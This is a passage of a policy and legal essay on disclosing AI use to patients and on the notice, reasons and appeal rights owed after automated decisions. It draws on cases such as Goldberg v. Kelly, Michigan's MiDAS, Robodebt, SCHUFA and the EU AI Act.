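Evidence from breast screening supports Kiener. Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, cite an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with AI support. When the system suggested a wrong category, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to below 20%, and even very experienced radiologists were right only 45.5% of the time. This one experiment shows that experts can follow bad advice often enough to make aversion an unreliable safeguard, though it does not show that doctors always defer to software.

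Even if it is inconsistent to disclose a tool's biases but not a doctor's, patients might deserve to hear about both. A hospital can also run a tool on thousands of old scans to find out whether it misses more cancers in one ethnic group, but it will rarely have such a figure for an individual doctor. If it knows that a tool is worse for some patients and uses it on them anyway, the comparison with a doctor's unmeasured biases does little to excuse not telling them. Hatherley would probably say that the hospital should not be using the tool on those patients at all.

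### Who takes the blame

Hatherley also argues that a duty to disclose could harm patients. Hospitals, doctors and developers might use disclosure as a "buffer" against accountability. If a faulty tool injures someone, they could say the patient knew it was being used and went ahead. Disclosure might also make careless uses of AI seem acceptable, because a doctor who mentioned them would appear to have done everything necessary.

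Spector-Bagdady and London share this worry. Consent makes some acts permissible that would otherwise be wrong, such as cutting into someone's body, but they deny that it can justify using a tool that lacks good evidence. Patients cannot assess that evidence. They rarely read or understand the long forms they sign on arrival, and if they refuse to sign, they often cannot get care at that clinic. This is a problem for the position of the emergency physician Kenneth Iserson, who told the journalist Stacey Kusterbeck that patients need to know whenever AI contributes to a clinical decision, but that the general treatment form can usually cover it.

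Yet Spector-Bagdady and London don't conclude that doctors may keep quiet. They compare an automatic alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with a chatbot that screens people for depression before a therapy appointment. Patients and doctors usually can't opt out of the alert, so its use has to rest on evidence that it is safe, effective and fair. The chatbot must meet the same standard, but patients can then decide whether to talk to it.

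Hatherley says that disclosure could shift blame onto the people informed, but he gives no case in which this has happened. The law could prevent it by requiring disclosure and stating that it never reduces anyone's liability. His argument is therefore a stronger objection to treating disclosure as a waiver than to disclosure itself.

One difficulty with the professional view is that it assumes the doctor can answer for the tool. Radiologists in Liège told Koshmanova and colleagues that radiologists remain responsible for the errors of software whose design they do not control. In Houston, participants disagreed about whether the doctor alone should be accountable. One clinician argued that if a model breaks six months after installation and the hospital has not monitored it, the hospital is accountable too.

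### Whether software resembles a textbook

Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026), in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, reject the comparison between AI and the other aids doctors use. They note that AI tools are hard to explain, lack consistent proof of clinical benefit and typically prompt an action, whereas a reference work only informs. A doctor opens a textbook to answer a question, but the hospital installs the AI software, and its advice almost always appears without the doctor asking for it. One physician in Houston could not think of a way for users to turn some models off. A radiologist in Liège complained that the software always gives an answer and never returns "I don't know".

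Opacity is the least convincing of these reasons to treat AI differently. As Stein and colleagues themselves point out, most physicians cannot explain exactly how a CT scanner works, but they rely on it because it is reliable. The lack of proven benefit and the unrequested advice are better reasons, since both weaken the assumption that a professional has chosen the tool and can vouch for it. Stein and colleagues still leave doctors considerable discretion. They think patients should know that AI is involved, but that doctors need not report every disagreement with it.

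*Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* suggests comparing AI with a trainee who takes part in an operation. Patients have a recognised interest in knowing who plays a meaningful part in their care, even if someone else is in charge. They have a weaker claim over how their doctor reasons than over what happens to their bodies. Comparing AI with a trainee fits better than comparing it with a textbook or a suture, because it makes the duty to disclose depend on how much the software contributes.

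### What patients say they want

Mello, Char and Xu (2025), in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, bring together several recent surveys of American adults:

- 60% would be uncomfortable with their doctor relying on AI;
- 70% to 80% had low expectations that AI would improve important aspects of their care;
- one-third trusted health care systems to use AI responsibly;
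- 63% said it was "very true" that they would want to be notified about AI in their care.

Hatherley claims that people may distrust algorithms without distrusting the doctors who use them. The first figure suggests that the distrust does extend to doctors. But people who report discomfort in a survey may still accept the treatment, and only experiments can show how many would refuse it.

*Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Platt, Nong and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,021 adults from the summer of 2023. Only 4.8% did not find notification important. The average rating was 3.39 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with about 3.1 in an earlier study of notification about the use of people's health information or tissue samples. People over 60 cared more (3.57) than those under 30 (3.14). The paper concludes that health systems should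 now ask when and how to notify patients, rather than whether to. But the statement that people rated named no particular tool and mentioned no drawback of notification, such as less time to discuss the illness.

Patients distinguish between uses of AI when researchers ask about particular ones. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, 28 of 42 heart patients thought it important to hear about every use of AI, yet some said in focus groups that they did not need to know about appointment scheduling. Kusterbeck also reports a survey of 600 adults in Florida, most of whom were comfortable with AI for scheduling but less so when it reads scans or recommends treatment. The patients in Liège were divided. One wanted to know about the software to understand that it had influenced the doctor's opinion.

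Stein and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the patient and family councils that advise an American hospital network. In a survey before the interviews, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), support for informing all patients about AI averaged 4.48. Support for letting patients opt out averaged 3.33, close to neutral, and support for giving AI sole responsibility for treatment decisions averaged 1.38. These people wanted to know about AI much more than they wanted the option to refuse it, which suggests that disclosure has value even when patients cannot refuse. However, almost all of them were white, about four in five had a degree, and all had volunteered to advise hospitals. Stein and colleagues accept that the results are unlikely to hold for the general public.

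Surveys cannot prove a moral duty, as Hatherley rightly says. They do weaken the assumption that patients regard diagnostic software as they regard sutures.

### Three schemes between silence and consent

Several schemes sort AI tools into tiers, so that a hospital tells patients about some tools, asks their consent for a few and perhaps uses the rest without telling them. Mello and colleagues consider the risk that a tool will cause physical harm and how far patients can act on the information, according to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*. They reject disclosure of every tool because it could overwhelm patients and erode their trust. Even when a tool doesn't require individual disclosure, they want organisations to be open about their use of AI and to involve patients in overseeing it. In an extract published by Stanford Health Policy (2025), they say they focus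 on tools with human oversight because autonomous AI is rare in health care. Utah has since begun a pilot in which an AI agent renews prescriptions.

Rose and Shapiro (2024) use five criteria in *An Ethically Supported Framework for Determining Patient Notification and Informed Consent Practices*. Four are the tool's autonomy, its departure from standard practice, whether it deals directly with patients, and the clinical risk it adds. The fifth is administrative burden, which counts against asking for consent. Rose defended this criterion to Kusterbeck by saying that long consent procedures can confuse patients and get in the way of good care. That concern is fair, but the criterion lets a hospital's workload reduce what patients hear, and the judges in *Montgomery* gave little weight to a similar complaint about short consultations.

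Stein and colleagues put a tier called assent between disclosure and informed consent. Disclosure is a written notice, such as one on a website, and the patient does not have to respond. For assent, staff tell the patient about the tool and use it only if the patient agrees, as they do before inserting a drip. Informed consent adds a discussion of risks, benefits and alternatives.

Their example of assent is an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. It records sensitive conversations and may introduce errors into the record, but a patient who refuses it loses nothing, because the doctor can write the notes. But refusing a chatbot that has been proven to make psychotherapy for depression more effective could leave the patient worse off, so the patient needs a full discussion first.

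| Scheme | Possible outcomes | What moves a tool to a higher tier |
|---|---|---|
| Mello and colleagues | Organisational openness alone, or disclosure to the patient as well | Risk of physical harm; more room for the patient to act |
| Rose and Shapiro | Nothing; notification; formal informed consent | Autonomy; departure from standard practice; direct contact with patients; clinical risk |
| Stein and colleagues | Disclosure; assent; informed consent | Low reliability; autonomy or a tendency for doctors to defer; sensitive data; harm from refusing |

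### One scan under the three schemes

The radiologist in the earlier case, whose software marks suspicious areas on a scan, might also examine the images and sign the report.

Mello and colleagues consider the risk of harm real, since the software could contribute to a missed tumour or a needless biopsy. If the hospital can arrange a reading without the software, there is good reason to tell the patient. If every scan goes through the software, the patient can do less about the risk, and a public statement might be enough. A hospital could therefore weaken its own duty to tell patients by not offering them an alternative.

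Rose and Shapiro's criteria point to notification at most. Ohio University's *Heritage College of Osteopathic Medicine researcher tackles ethics of AI* (2024), which describes their scheme, lists interpreting radiology tests among AI's supportive uses. *Artificial intelligence in trauma care* interprets the scheme as requiring only notification when a clinician stays in charge, but full consent for autonomous systems or for diagnostic systems that significantly alter clinical standards. Rose also told Kusterbeck, however, that formal consent is needed if a tool suggests a significant change to the treatment plan. Nobody knows before the reading whether the marks will change anything, so the natural time to mention them is when the doctor proposes the biopsy, which requires the patient's consent anyway.

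Under Stein and colleagues' scheme, a written notice would be enough if the software is very reliable and the radiologist judges independently. If radiologists defer to the software as they did in the mammography experiment, their oversight is only nominal, and the same software would require informed consent. Greater accuracy lowers the risk of using a tool but may make refusing it more dangerous, which calls for a full discussion when the tool is of intermediate risk.

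None of the three schemes would require the hospital to get the patient's approval before an ordinary scan if the software is reliable and the radiologist really checks its work. They also leave much of the decision with the hospital. Rose and Shapiro wrote mainly for hospital administrators, and Stein and colleagues expect each health system to set its own risk levels. These schemes keep professional discretion but move it from the individual doctor to a committee.

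### Laws that overrule the professional

Some legislators have been unwilling to leave disclosure to doctors or hospitals. Existing American law gave patients little to rely on. The law professor Sara Gerke says in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) that informed consent does not necessarily require doctors to disclose their use of AI in most cases, and that few courts have considered the question.

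Texas has passed two laws that require health care providers to tell patients when they use AI. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, requires health practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell patients and to review all records the AI creates. Penalties run up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a deliberate one. The second law, in force since 1 January 2026, added a disclosure rule to the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025). Health care providers who use AI in a service or treatment must tell the patient by the day the service or treatment begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The notice must be clear and in plain language, but it can be a link to a web page. Patients cannot sue under this law. The state's attorney general enforces it and must first give the provider 60 days to correct a violation.

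The second law may not cover the scan. Its prescribed notice tells people that they are "interacting with" an AI system, and Pierce (2025), in *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws*, an article for the Texas Medical Association, reads the duty as applying when the patient interacts with AI. A patient arguably does not interact with software that processes their images in another room. *S.B. No. 1188* does cover this patient, because the radiologist uses the software for diagnosis, but Pierce notes that it does not specify how to disclose that use. A general notice could therefore tell the patient very little. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* argues that disclosure should go beyond stating that AI is used and describe what it does in the patient's care.

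Italy's broader rule, Article 7 of Law 132/2025, requires disclosure whenever doctors use AI in a patient's care, according to Santangelo and colleagues. They instead recommend matching disclosure to how material the AI's role is, and they see no need for a separate signed form for every background algorithm.

On 21 May 2026, Alberta's medical regulator, the College of Physicians and Surgeons of Alberta, issued *When using AI, what does a physician or physician assistant need to tell patients*. The guidance requires doctors to tell patients whenever they use AI, even if it only takes notes. They must explain its role, benefits, risks and limitations in plain language, and obtain consent "where appropriate". A radiologist in Calgary who uses AI to read a scan must therefore tell the patient, but can still judge whether to ask for permission.

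## The case for notice and appeal in place of approval

Patients can refuse a treatment whether or not software recommended it, but a rejected loan applicant has no offer to refuse. If a bank needed applicants' approval to reject them, hardly anyone would give it, and the bank would have to lend to almost everyone who asked. A benefits office would face the same problem when it stops a payment or demands money back. Supporters of the third view conclude that lenders and officials owe the affected person notice of the decision, the reasons for it, and a hearing before someone who can change it, but not a veto.

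The reasoning is that these decisions depend more on rules and facts than on the affected person's values. Claimants have no special authority over who should qualify for a benefit, but they often know better than the office what they earned in a given week or why a form was late. A hearing lets them use that knowledge if they learn of the decision in time to contest it and understand the reasons well enough to answer them.

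### A hearing before the money stops

The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). Twenty New York City residents sued because officials had stopped their welfare payments or were about to. One of them, Juan DeJesus, had lost his payments for refusing treatment for drug addiction, though he said he did not use drugs. The Constitution forbids states to deprive anyone of property without "due process of law", and the court had to decide what process officials owed recipients before stopping their payments.

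The city already gave notice. A caseworker with doubts discussed them with the recipient, and if a supervisor agreed that payments should end, the city sent a letter with its reasons. The recipient then had seven days to ask a higher official for a review, but could argue only in writing. If the official sided with the caseworker, payments stopped at once. A full hearing came later, and recipients who won received back payment. State rules required that hearing within ten working days of a request, but officials admitted they did not meet the limit.

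The judges found no fault with the letter, but they objected that recipients could not speak to the official who decided. Many recipients could not write well enough to defend themselves on paper, and the caseworker who had gathered the evidence against them could not be relied on to present their side. The court therefore required the state to let recipients appear in person and question adverse witnesses before it stopped payments. An impartial official had to decide the case and give reasons. Recipients could bring a lawyer, but the state did not have to provide one.

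The timing mattered because people on welfare might lose "the very means by which to live" while they waited. They would also be too busy finding food and rent to fight the decision. The city replied that it would end up paying people who did not qualify and would probably never get the money back. The court accepted this but held that the recipients' need outweighed the cost to the city.

### Three factors to weigh

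The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) set out a general test for how much procedure the government owes. Judges weigh three factors:

- the private interest that the official action affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrong decision, and the probable value of further safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative work that further safeguards would bring.

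In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court held that George Eldridge was not entitled to a hearing before losing his Social Security disability payments. Disability payments, unlike welfare, do not depend on financial need, so the judges expected that many recipients would have something else to live on. Decisions about eligibility also relied largely on doctors' written reports, which a personal appearance was less likely to correct. As in New York, a person who won the later hearing could recover everything owed.

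Justice William Brennan, who had written the *Goldberg* opinion, dissented in *Mathews*, noting that the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession after the payments stopped. Justice Hugo Black had raised a different objection in his *Goldberg* dissent, that nobody can predict the outcome of the next case when judges balance interests case by case. *Mathews* gave his objection some support, because judges applying its test ask the right questions but can still disagree about the answer even when they agree on all the facts.

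### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify benefit fraud and impose penalties. The system flagged 53,633 cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court described how Michigan's automated unemployment system handled suspected fraud, according to people who sued over it. The system sent people a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked because their benefits had ended. If they did not answer within ten days, the system found fraud by default. A letter then accused them of intentionally misleading the agency but did not give the facts behind the accusation. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000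 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the agency's notices in 2014 inadequate, which kept people from appealing in time.

Michigan Public reported the best-known figure for the system's errors, 93%, in December 2016, when the state had reviewed only some of the cases. The final count, which covers people who had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed, appears in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

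| How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together these come to about 44,000 reversals, or 70% of the cases. The agency adds that in most of them the person had received too much money but had not meant to cheat. The computer therefore often detected a real overpayment but wrongly classified it as fraud. This error was serious because Michigan's penalty for fraud was 400%, according to a lawyer for the accused in WDET's *Hundreds Still Awaiting Vindication After Being Accused of Unemployment Fraud* (2017), so a finding of fraud added $4,000 to a $1,000 overpayment.

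The first *Mathews* factor, the private interest, is therefore weighty. Besides the penalties, the state took people's wages and tax refunds, and it charged 186 people with crimes but later dropped the charges, according to the Detroit television station WXYZ.

On the second factor, the reversal rates are evidence against letting the computer decide alone. The rate was lower for cases that went to an investigator, but 44% is still high, and the difference does not prove that investigators halved the errors, since they may have received different cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) provides better evidence of what notice could have added. It breaks down 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement. In 15% of them, about 1,030 cases, the agency reached the claimant and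 learned something new. In another 72%, it had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, a practice the U.S. Department of Labor later disallowed.

Averaging gives the wrong weekly income for anyone whose earnings start or stop partway through the period. Suppose a worker earns $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other seven. The average is about $460 a week, so the worker appears to have earned wages while claiming to have none. A few payslips would correct the error if someone asked for them before deciding. The agency also has to hear from the person to determine whether any misreporting was deliberate, because wage records don't show intent.

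The third factor is the government's burden. Contacting tens of thousands of people does take staff, but the agency had already paid the benefits, so it had little to lose by waiting a few weeks for an answer. It also saved less than it seemed to, because it later had to review 62,784 cases and refund more than $20.8 million. On these facts, all three factors favour a hearing before any penalty, and I know of no plausible weighting that reverses this result.

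The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automated fraud findings in August 2015. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) explains that an agreement in a federal lawsuit then made its new practices binding. In a separate case, people the system had accused claimed the state had violated their right to due process. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) allowed them to seek money from the state, and Michigan agreed later that year to pay $20 million.

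### Robodebt

Australia made a similar mistake with averages on a larger scale. Under a scheme known as Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the government compared the income welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If someone did not explain a difference, the system spread the annual figure evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result. Students who had worked only in the summer could seem to have earned money all year.

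People were supposed to get a letter before the system calculated a debt. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, reported in 2017 that the early letters were unclear and left out the phone number of the team that could help. Some never arrived. Deanna Amato, a council worker in Melbourne, learned of her debt when the government took her tax refund. She sued, and in November 2019 the government conceded that averaging could not establish what she owed.

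In 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The settlement added A$112 million to the refunds. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

A clear letter listing the fortnights in question and the income the system assumed for each would have let many people correct the figures before any debt existed. It would not have helped those who had thrown their payslips away years before. The government had no proof that they owed a debt and expected them to disprove it, and notice cannot make up for missing evidence.

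Robodebt also shows that an appeal can correct the decision in one person's case without stopping the system that produced it. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare cases, ruled that averaging did not prove a debt. The government neither challenged the ruling nor changed its method, and the scheme continued for more than two years.

### When the appeal comes after the harm

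Critics object that an appeal comes too late. Back payment would not have returned the Eldridges' house, and a worker who clears their name after a year has spent that year under an accusation of fraud. Requiring explicit approval avoids this because the decision doesn't take effect until the person has answered.

Defenders reply that the government can delay a decision's effect until the person has had a chance to contest it. It can keep paying an urgent benefit until the hearing, or hold off collecting a penalty. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Goldberg* that a state needs only one hearing if it holds the full hearing before cutting off benefits. For urgent benefits, this delay gives people most of the protection that an approval requirement would, without letting them veto the decision.

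Black objected that the government would have to keep paying people it was convinced had no right to the money, including some who had lied to get it. He also predicted that officials would protect themselves by investigating applicants for longer before approving them, so that some people in need would never receive anything. That prediction is plausible, and a hearing would not help the people harmed. His argument is much weaker against delaying a penalty for benefits already paid, as in Michigan, because the delay does not add to the overpayment.

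A more awkward problem is that the pause usually depends on someone asking for it, and few people appeal. In Michigan, appeals had resolved 4,955 fraud cases, while nobody had appealed in 62,784 others. To prevent harm to people who don't appeal, an office has to hold back the penalty until it has heard from the person, or at least until someone has checked the evidence.

### Reasons for refusing a loan

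First-time loan applicants have no existing payment to continue, but the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to explain any "adverse action", such as refusing credit, closing an account, worsening its terms or declining to raise a limit. Lenders can either send the reasons or tell applicants how to get them.

Regulation B implements the act, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, publishes an official interpretation of it. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It must give the principal reasons, which must be the factors it actually considered or scored. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help. A lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

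One method suggested in the interpretation is for the lender to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. If those people averaged 40 points for payment history, 30 for income and 20 for length of residence, and the refused applicant got 15, 28 and 8, the shortfalls are 25, 2 and 12. The lender should then name payment history and length of residence in the notice, but need not explain that the residence was too short or how long would have been enough.

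This protection is weaker than what *Goldberg* gave welfare recipients. The applicant gets no hearing, and the lender doesn't have to disclose that software made the decision. But an applicant who learns that the lender counted a debt they had already repaid can correct the record and apply again.

The subtraction works because a traditional score is a sum of points. In many machine-learning models the factors interact, so no factor has a fixed number of points. Lenders instead use separate methods to estimate which factors mattered. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) warned that these estimates only approximate the model and that lenders must be able to check them. It concluded that a lender may not use a model for credit decisions if the model is too opaque for the lender to give accurate reasons.

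The CFPB withdrew this circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency gave general reasons, chiefly that guidance should reduce the burden on companies and that it was cutting back enforcement. It did not argue that opaque models deserve an exception, and it said the withdrawals were not necessarily final. The act and the regulation still require lenders that use AI to give specific reasons, but they face less federal pressure to comply.

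A larger change came in April 2026, when the CFPB removed from Regulation B liability for "disparate impact", which covered lending criteria that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group. The National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* does not list the notice rule among the core changes. But a notice is less useful if the applicant can no longer challenge the factor it reveals. Mondaq's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* notes that disparate-impact claims remain possible for home loans under the Fair Housing Act, and that state laws are unaffected. The changes took effect in July, and two organisations sued over them in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

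States can also enforce the duty to give reasons. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest denied several allegations about its lending but agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle them. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, employees chose the reasons for a refusal from a drop-down menu that lacked some of the factors in Earnest's models, such as the default rate at the applicant's college. If the real reason was missing, they picked another. Earnest later had a model generate the reasons. When the model failed to produce a specific one, an employee had to work out why the software had refused the loan without being able to see how it had reached that result.

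## How current laws on automated decisions draw the line

American credit law requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal, whether a person or a computer made the decision. Newer laws apply only when a computer took part, so their drafters must specify how serious a decision has to be, how large the software's part in it has to be, and what the operator then owes the affected person. The operator might owe notice before or after the decision, a right to object, a request for approval, or a review by a human.

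Laws identify high-stakes decisions either by an open standard or by a list. Data protection law in the EU and the UK uses an open standard, which covers decisions with legal effects and any others that affect a person about as much. American states generally use lists. California's list covers finance and lending, housing, education, work and healthcare, according to Mondaq's *Updates To The CCPA Regulations*. According to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026), Colorado's list also includes insurance and essential government services, and it covers decisions about prices as well as refusals.

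A list of covered decisions is easier to apply than an open standard, but it leaves out some serious decisions. Suppose an insurer's software doubles a driver's premium. Colorado's law covers the price of insurance, California's list omits insurance, and the EU's AI Act lists life and health insurance but not motor insurance. Under EU data protection law, coverage would depend on how seriously the increase affects that driver. An open standard like this can take into account that a driver needs a car to get to work, but neither the driver nor the insurer can predict the result with certainty.

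The software's part in the decision causes more trouble, because an operator can change it by adding an employee.

### A ban with three exceptions

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, meaning one made without meaningful human involvement, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement.

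Operators may still take such decisions in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

An operator that relies on a contract or consent must let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or religion.

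Of the provisions discussed here, the consent exception in Article 22 comes closest to requiring explicit approval. But a loan applicant who consents agrees to let a computer decide before anyone knows the outcome, so they haven't approved a refusal if one follows. Consent must also be freely given, which a bank will have difficulty showing if it turns away everyone who withholds consent.

Banks are therefore more likely to rely on the contract exception. It applies only if the automated decision is "necessary" for the contract, which is open to doubt because banks made loans long before they had software. European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that automation is not necessary if a less intrusive method would work as well. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed an amendment that would settle the doubt in the operators' favour by applying the exception even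 if a human could have taken the decision.

Under the 2018 guidelines, an employee who clicks "confirm" on every refusal does not take the decision out of Article 22. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If the review meets these conditions, the decision is no longer solely automated, and the applicant loses the rights that come with Article 22, including the right to contest the decision. The bank chooses between these arrangements for the applicant, though some applicants might well prefer a careful initial review to an appeal.

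### When a score is already a decision

SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency, calculates scores and supplies them to lenders. After a lender rejected a loan applicant based on such a score, the applicant asked SCHUFA for the data behind it. SCHUFA provided the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, decide whom to lend to.

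The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that defence in December 2023. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused loans to almost all consumers who applied with a poor score.

The judges worried that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, applicants could demand an explanation only from the lender, which generally does not know how the agency reached the score. They also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so it protects even people who have never heard of it and have not objected.

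The ruling undermines the kind of argument the UK Home Office made for its visa tool, that software which only sorts applications does not decide them. When officials nearly always follow the sorting, it determines the outcome. The ruling's weak point is the word "strongly", which is hard to apply in less extreme cases. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores plainly draws strongly on the score. If it refuses 60 of every 100, this is much less clear, partly because people with low scores often have other problems that would have led an employee to refuse them anyway.

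### What an explanation has to contain

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions. The same court explained what this means in February 2025, in a case about a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. An Austrian phone company had refused the customer the contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor credit risk.

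The court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, in a form she can follow. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation satisfies this duty. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. An applicant might learn, for instance, that one fewer missed payment would have produced a passing score, information that American credit notices do not have to include.

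Agencies often reply that such details are trade secrets. Under the ruling, an agency that claims this must give the details to the regulator or a court, which weighs secrecy against the customer's interest and decides how much she may see. National law may not deny access in every case involving a trade secret. In 2026, the Dutch data protection authority drafted guidance on explaining automated decisions.

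### The EU AI Act after the 2026 delay

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers many decisions that humans share with software. It classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, and its Annex III lists most of the high-risk uses that concern decisions about individuals. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) names recruitment, creditworthiness assessment, education, migration and the administration of justice among them.

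Under Article 26(11), which activeMind.legal reproduces, operators must inform people if a high-risk system from that list makes decisions about them or assists in making them. This is a far lower threshold than requiring a decision to be based "solely" on automation. Similarly, Legal 500 reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as a duty of a high-risk system's operator, so adding a human does not by itself make the system less high-risk.

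Article 86 adds a right to an explanation after the decision. According to the text in Holistic AI's *Article 86*, the affected person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Few laws on automated decisions give this much weight to the affected person's own assessment. The right applies only if EU law does not already provide it elsewhere. Since the Dun & Bradstreet ruling already covers solely automated decisions, Article 86 will matter most to people whose cases a human actually considered.

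Both duties apply only to systems listed in Annex III. Diagnostic software that counts as high-risk because it is a medical device falls under a different annex, so a patient whose radiologist uses it has to rely on clinical disclosure laws such as Italy's.

Operators were due to start complying in August 2026. Shortly before then, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, mostly because the technical standards were late and several countries had not set up their regulators. Article 26, including the duty to inform people, now applies to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027.

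The amendment did not postpone Article 86. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the starting date as 2 August 2026, so people formally already have a right to an explanation. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the rules for classifying systems as high-risk among the postponed sections. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until those rules apply, so the right does not yet cover any system. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to systems listed in Annex III, which is already public. The bank's argument seems slightly stronger, because Article 86 covers only a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", not everything the annex describes.

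Older systems may be exempt for much longer. Legal 500 explains that the act covers a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but a private bank could keep using an unchanged scoring model from 2026 indefinitely without the act applying. Lenders update their models as the economy shifts, so how long the exemption lasts in practice depends on what counts as a significant change.

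### Britain turns the ban into a permission

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions came into force in February 2026, generally lets operators make significant decisions by software alone. Operators no longer have to fit one of the three exceptions and can rely on almost any of the usual legal grounds for using personal data. The Act still bans such decisions, with narrow exceptions, when they use sensitive data such as health records.

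In return, operators must give people information about decisions made about them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards resemble the rights that the GDPR attaches to its contract and consent exceptions. The change therefore makes little difference for a refused loan, since a lender in either place can usually argue that it needs the decision for a contract and must provide much the same safeguards afterwards. It matters more to an organisation that has neither a contract with the person nor their consent, such as a credit agency.

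The British act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can also specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement, so they can change the test without a new act. British courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but are not bound by it, so a credit agency in London can still argue that it only supplies scores.

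### California's notice, exit and appeal

California's privacy regulator issued the state's rules to implement the California Consumer Privacy Act. Businesses that use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The definition covers technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, and most disputes will be about how much human involvement is enough to fall outside it. Under the test set out in Taft's *Reminder* (2026), the human reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

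An employee who sees only a score and a "confirm" button fails the second part of the test, even with full authority to overrule the software, because there is nothing else to analyse. A bank could fix this by putting payslips and bank statements on the same screen, as long as the employee reads them.

If the technology replaces the human, the business must tell people before the decision what it uses the technology for and how they can exercise their right to opt out. They can also ask afterwards how the system processed their data and how the business used the output.

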